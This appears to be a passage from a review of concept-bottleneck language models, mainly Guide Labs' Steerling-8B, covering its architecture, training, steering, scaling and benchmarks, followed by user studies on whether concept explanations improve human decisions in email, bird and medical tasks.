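At each position in the text, Steerling's 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a token's weights W to get the token's logit. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The named part k is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each Atlas concept. The weight is the concept's value for this position, between 0 and 1. The part u is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and the residual ε is whatever remains. Since the last step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

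logit = sum of (concept value × concept vector · W) + ε · W

The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

Suppose the text so far is "The jury returned its" and hidden states have only two coordinates. Let h be (1, 2) and the weights for "verdict" be (2, 1). Two named concepts and one unnamed concept are active.

| Part | Value | Vector | Vector · (2, 1) | Contribution |
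|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Criminal trials" | 0.9 | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 3.6 |
| "Formal tone" | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.4 | (−1.5, 1) | −2 | −0.8 |
| Residual | | (0.25, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Logit for "verdict"** | | | | **4.0** |

Multiplying h by the weights directly also gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Setting "criminal trials" to zero and leaving the other rows unchanged lowers the logit by 3.6, to 0.4, which matches the table.

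The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concept vectors leave over, so exactness doesn't show that the concept values are right. Suppose the concept layer had failed to detect the trial and given "criminal trials" a value of 0. The residual would then be (1.6, 1.1) and contribute 4.3, and the logit would still be 4.0. The hidden state of any language model can be split into named vectors plus a residual with an equally exact sum. Training has to keep the residual small and make the values match their names.

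### Training the parts to do different jobs

Besides the usual penalty for wrong tokens, Steerling's training has three others. The first compares the concept values with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model computes the chance that the concept appears at least once:

chunk value = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's values at the chunk's hidden tokens, the ones the model has to predict. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.93, so one confident token is enough.

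A reconstruction penalty shrinks the residual by training the unnamed concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. An independence penalty, which grows with the covariance between the named and unnamed parts, discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so this penalty can miss nonlinear duplication. A later stage of training also applied the independence penalty to the residual.

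Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. At least half the time during the main training run, the predicted concept values are replaced with the Atlas labels to limit leakage. In a smaller test model, phasing out this replacement didn't change language performance, but the fit between concepts and the tokens they promote fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Evidently, the model could predict text well without meaningful concepts. Steerling's later training also phased out the replacement, but its fit score stayed near 3.8.

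### How much of a prediction runs through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept layer's share of a prediction as

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

using the total contribution of each part to the logit. In the "verdict" example, this is (4.1 + 0.8) / (4.1 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.875. Steerling's average was 0.876 before instruction tuning (further training to follow requests).

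This figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named part had contributed 0.5 and the unnamed part 4.4, the score would still be 0.875, but the named share would be 9 per cent instead of 73. Madsen and colleagues report only the combined score, so the share a reader could follow by name is unknown. It may be much lower than 0.876, because the unnamed concepts are three times as numerous and are trained to fill every gap.

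The residual seems to matter little in the finished model, since Guide Labs found that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a small model trained without a residual scored about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, compared with 36 per cent for the same model with one.

### Steering the text

An easy way to steer the model is to change a concept's value in the table and recompute the logit. Guide Labs instead scales the concept's vector to length one, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the hidden state at every layer from a certain depth onwards. Later layers then process the added vector, so the simple sum no longer predicts the full effect on the text.

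Steerling is a diffusion model that fills in the hidden tokens of a 64-token block in any order, rather than strictly from left to right. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that the method adds the vector only at positions the model hasn't filled in yet. The steering therefore fades as the block fills up, which helps preserve text quality.

To suppress a concept, the method pushes the hidden state in the direction opposite to the concept and lowers the logits of tokens that the concept makes more likely. It leaves alone the logits of tokens that the concept makes less likely, because subtracting the concept from every logit would raise theirs. Suppressing a concept about publishing, for example, would then promote unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

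The concept layer alone didn't make the model easy to steer. After the main training run, roughly one third of concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues link this problem to rarer concepts. They added four short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating and expressing them. The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 2, that a language model gave to texts about 72 random concepts.

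| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept described in the prompt, before the added training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the added training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, in the later model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than prompting does, but it produces worse writing. On the combined score, the later model with steering only matched the earlier model with prompting.

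### What happens as the models grow

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer worsens predictions more in larger models. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. The transformers had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters. They trained several sizes of each of the four designs at four compute budgets, then estimated the lowest loss (average prediction error) each design could reach at each budget.

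The budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, though the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these. The paper's best-fitting curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, whose actual loss was 2.72.

They conclude that the concept layer adds a small, fixed amount to the loss, rather than an amount that grows with compute. They base this on the exponents of the fitted curves and give no single figure for the extra loss. According to those exponents, ten times as much compute reduced the loss of left-to-right models by 13 per cent without the concept layer and 15 per cent with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11 and 15 per cent.

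The improvement with scale probably looks steeper than it is because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, the layer handicaps small models. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, so the layer takes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model's parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling's. The trend is therefore weak grounds for predicting that models with the layer would eventually overtake the others. The experiment is evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

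All four of their interpretability measures improved with compute in the test runs. The picture within Steerling's own training is more mixed:

| Measure | Main training | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
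| Concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

After instruction tuning, the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more than at either earlier stage. The concept loss is nearly uninformative because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, as in Atlas's test, a detector that gave every concept the same probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' release post gives a more useful figure, a score of 96.2 per cent for detecting named concepts on a ranking measure where guessing scores 50 per cent.

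For the alignment score, the language model Mistral-Small-3.1 judged whether the tokens that a concept promotes most strongly fit the concept's name. The same model had also named the concepts, so a human check of this score would be worthwhile.

### Capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size, which they estimate used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned versions. The two sets of benchmarks partly overlap.

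| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's score is about 11 per cent below the average of its peers, which is respectable given the difference in compute. After instruction tuning, the gap is 26 per cent. These figures don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in data, compute and training method. Isolating it would require a comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the layer.

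All these peers are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Steerling's base model solved 8.5 per cent of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval benchmark and 44 per cent of a set of school-level mathematics problems. Steerling shows that a concept layer can work in a fluent language model, but nobody has shown this for a model as capable as the leading ones.

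### Who has checked the results

Guide Labs ran all of these tests itself and has a commercial interest in the results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced the June 2026 launch of a platform that runs on the instruction-tuned model. Independent evaluations are hard to find. A forum post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

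The post gives an argument but no test, and the objection is only partly right. Changing a concept's value while holding the rest fixed does change the logit. But the residual makes up for any error in the concept values, so the model can produce the same text whether or not those values are correct. Guide Labs has published the weights, so outsiders could measure the share of predictions that comes from named concepts and check the concept values against human labels.

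### The layers below the concepts

Even if every value matched its name, the sum would still come after 32 opaque layers. The table for "verdict" gives "criminal trials" a value of 0.9 but does not show why. The layers may have responded to the word "jury" or to a name that often appears in crime reports, and the table would look the same in either case.

Steerling has two other tools that help a little. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output, using integrated gradients with a hidden token as the baseline. The other retrieves similar passages from the training data, though Madsen and colleagues stress that a passage's similarity doesn't show that it caused the output.

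Other designs are meant to make the inner layers themselves easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues sort interpretable language models into five families by design principle. Concept layers such as CB-LLM's belong to "concept alignment", Backpack models to "representational decomposability", and additive models to "functional transparency".

Explicit modularization divides the network into many small experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them, so that an analyst can trace which experts processed it. MONET, one such design, builds hundreds of thousands of narrow experts from a compact set of parameters. The routing can overload some experts and leave others almost unused.

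"Latent sparsity induction" keeps the standard transformer but forces most of its connections or activations towards zero during training. Models with few connections have developed small circuits that researchers can follow from layer to layer, which a concept layer at the end of the network can't provide. However, these models run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale up. Sparsity also doesn't label the units, and a unit with few connections may still respond to several unrelated things.

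## Whether concept explanations help people decide

A concept layer can pass every technical test without helping the person who reads it. Koh and colleagues reported gains from correcting concepts, but the corrections came from a simulated expert who never made mistakes. Real users may miss an error, change a value that was right, or ignore the concepts. The model's answer may also help them without any explanation, so a fair test compares people who see both the answer and the concepts with people who see only the answer.

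### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, made this comparison in two online studies with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people looked at photos of sparrows and chose between two species, Le Conte's and Savannah. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of support:

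- no help
- the model's label only
- the label and six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not
- the same display, but with boxes that people could switch on or off to see whether the label changed.

Three of the six concepts supported each answer. For instance, "time pressure" was evidence that an email was fraudulent, and "striped chest" was evidence that a bird was a Savannah sparrow. The model was right about eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80 per cent.

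| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from the label. Seeing the concepts added two or three points, and being able to change them added one at most. For emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly. For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, and neither did significantly better than the label-only group. Groups of about 90 people with ten answers each are too small to reliably measure a difference of a few points, so seeing concepts may have an effect of that size.

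Concepts may help most when the model is wrong. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw only the label were right 55 per cent of the time. People who also saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, about the same as people without help. The group with changeable concepts scored in between and was not significantly better than the label-only group.

The sparrow study did not repeat this result. Its published averages imply that, on misclassified photos, people were right roughly 70 per cent of the time without help, 55 per cent with the label, 50 per cent with fixed concepts and 60 per cent with changeable concepts. The only evidence that seeing concepts protects people from a model's errors is therefore one comparison on emails, which was only just significant.

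### Who changed the concepts, and whether it helped

People were more likely to change a concept that the model had detected wrongly than one it had detected correctly, but they left most of the errors unchanged. In the email study, they changed 22 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and 9 per cent of the correctly detected ones. For sparrows, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent.

People classified 88 per cent of sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they had changed none. For emails, accuracy was similar, at 82 per cent when they had changed at least one concept and 83 per cent when they had changed none.

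The choice of concepts probably explains much of this difference. Bogani and colleagues picked sparrow concepts that differ between the two species, so a person who sets all six correctly has identified the bird. When they gave the second stage of each model the true concepts, the sparrow model classified all 59 test photos correctly and the email model reached 93 per cent accuracy. The email concepts were also harder to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the study's items independently and agreed on 90 per cent of the sparrow concepts but only 74 per cent of the email concepts. A user who switches off "operational tone" may understand the phrase differently.

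About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). Leaving them out raised the sparrow group's accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent, which was significantly better than the label-only group's 79. But this comparison is unfair because it removes the least active people from only one group.

Bogani and colleagues reply that keener participants can't be the whole explanation, since the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. Their supplementary tables weaken this reply, because the odds of a correct answer also rose for emails. After the exclusion, the odds went from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people without help for sparrows, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails. A better argument for changing concepts is that people who used the feature did better on the sparrows where they changed something than on those where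 they didn't, although they chose when to do it.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when people find the task hard, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people actively use them. This fits the results, but two tasks aren't enough to tell which of these conditions matter. The sparrow task was less familiar and also had clearer concepts, so either could have made the difference.

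An earlier experiment also found more benefit in seeing concepts than in changing them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model. Adding concepts to the advice raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model, and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a less accurate one. Players who changed concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Each group had only 13 players, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

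### How many concepts people can use

The email and sparrow studies deliberately used only six concepts, partly because of an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues. They showed ten photos to each of 125 people recruited online. Some participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each photo. The interface used their marks to compute a score for each of four possible scenes, and the scene with the highest score was the prediction of the model's answer. Another group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts.

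| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photo | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With 32 concepts, people spent about 1.4 seconds on each one, compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, and they missed more of them. The extra concepts did not improve their predictions. With example photos instead of concepts, people predicted almost as well and took less time.

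Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32 concepts, but they base this limit on people's stated preferences. When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82 per cent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent chose 64. Recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts, so 32 is better treated as a maximum than as a target.

### Results with clinicians

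Concept explanations should be easier for professionals to use because they already know the concepts of their field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 16 images. The dermatologists first saw each image with only the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with an added explanation that named a feature dermatologists look for and outlined it on the image. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

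The gain is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per doctor. Every doctor saw the explanations in the second round, so practice or memory of the images may account for part of the gain. The model predicted the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs rather than a strict bottleneck, so a feature shown on the screen may not have contributed to the diagnosis.

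In a second experiment by Furby and colleagues, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images using a bottleneck model with 22 concepts, which they could correct. Seven of them made 93 changes to the concepts in total, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often made the concept values more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, which suggests that the model gave little weight to the features clinicians cared about. Clinicians who changed concepts were 78.6 per cent accurate, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't.

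The effect of explanations can vary widely between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a version of ProtoPNet, which explains its estimates with pieces of training images instead of named concepts. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they also saw its explanation. The further drop was not significant. Two clinicians improved by about seven days with the explanations, while two others got worse by more than four. None of the factors the researchers had asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

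The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies that evaluated concept-based explanations with clinicians, and it calls their results promising. In the largest study, with 46 participants, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75 per cent of cases, but this figure measures opinion. Some of the other studies had only five or seven participants.

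### Trust and reliance

Developers often offer explanations to increase trust in a model, but more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. People should accept the model's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones.

In the email and sparrow studies, concepts had no significant effect on overall trust. On one of eight questions, people who had changed concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could beat a human novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails, and 4 instead of 5 for sparrows. This difference appeared only after the researchers left out people who never changed anything. Some loss of trust would be reasonable in people who had just found mistakes. People were more confident in their own answers with changeable concepts than without help in the sparrow study, but not in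 the email study.

Seeing wrongly detected concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrows that the model classified correctly, Bogani and colleagues found that people who could not change the concepts tended to follow the label less often as the number of wrong concepts rose, while those who could change them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was barely significant, and neither trend was significant on its own.

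Furby and colleagues interpret their skin-image results as evidence that correcting the model's concepts keeps clinicians from trusting it too much. Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82 per cent of the images where they changed nothing and on 66 per cent of those where they changed a concept. The model was right on 70 per cent. But clinicians may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

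Confidence and trust can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that both rose significantly when dermatologists saw explanations, but their diagnoses did not improve significantly. The explanations in that study included features that the model was unsure about, whereas the 2025 study showed only the feature its model was most confident about. In the ultrasound study, confidence rose slightly but trust did not. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had relied on it more.

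### What short online tasks leave open

A person who decides that the model is wrong knows the right answer if there are only two options, but still has 199 to choose from if there are 200 bird species. Telling more classes apart also usually takes more concepts. Concepts might help more in such a task because people would be less sure of themselves, or they might help less because there would be too much to read.

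Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn which of the model's concepts were unreliable. Many real decisions also come without feedback. A clinician who uses a system for a year might still learn which concepts to distrust, or might stop looking at them. The participants, who were recruited from an online panel and paid £1.30 with the chance of a £5 bonus, also had less at stake than a doctor or a bank's fraud investigator.

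Bogani and colleagues simplified the tasks in ways that favoured the model. They removed senders' addresses from the emails, because an address can reveal a fraud and was not among the concepts. They also used only photos in which every relevant part of the bird was visible. Outside the laboratory, people would have evidence that the model lacks and would be unable to check some concepts.

The sparrow study also lost 38 per cent of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed were in the group without AI support. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of AI support look smaller than it was.

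### Choosing what to show and when to allow corrections

Six to eight concepts are a sensible number to show at first. If a model has hundreds, the display can show those that contribute most to the difference between the model's two leading answers and put the rest behind a button. It should also show how much of that difference the visible concepts don't account for. If the logits of two species differ by 4.0 and the concepts on the screen account for 3.4, the display should show that the other 0.6 comes from elsewhere.

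Before letting users correct a model's concept values, a developer can have two people label the same sample of items. If they often disagree about a concept, as with the emails, it is better to show the concept's value without inviting changes. Corrections also waste users' time if more accurate concept values don't improve the model's answers, as in the skin-image experiment.

Simple yes-or-no switches with an undo button suit concepts that are either present or absent. A third of people never touched the switches, so a direct question about one decisive and uncertain concept, such as "Is the chest striped?", might work better than six optional switches. Bogani and colleagues did not test such questions. A mistaken correction can replace a good answer with a bad one, especially if the model is usually more accurate than its users, so the original answer should stay on screen next to the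 corrected one.
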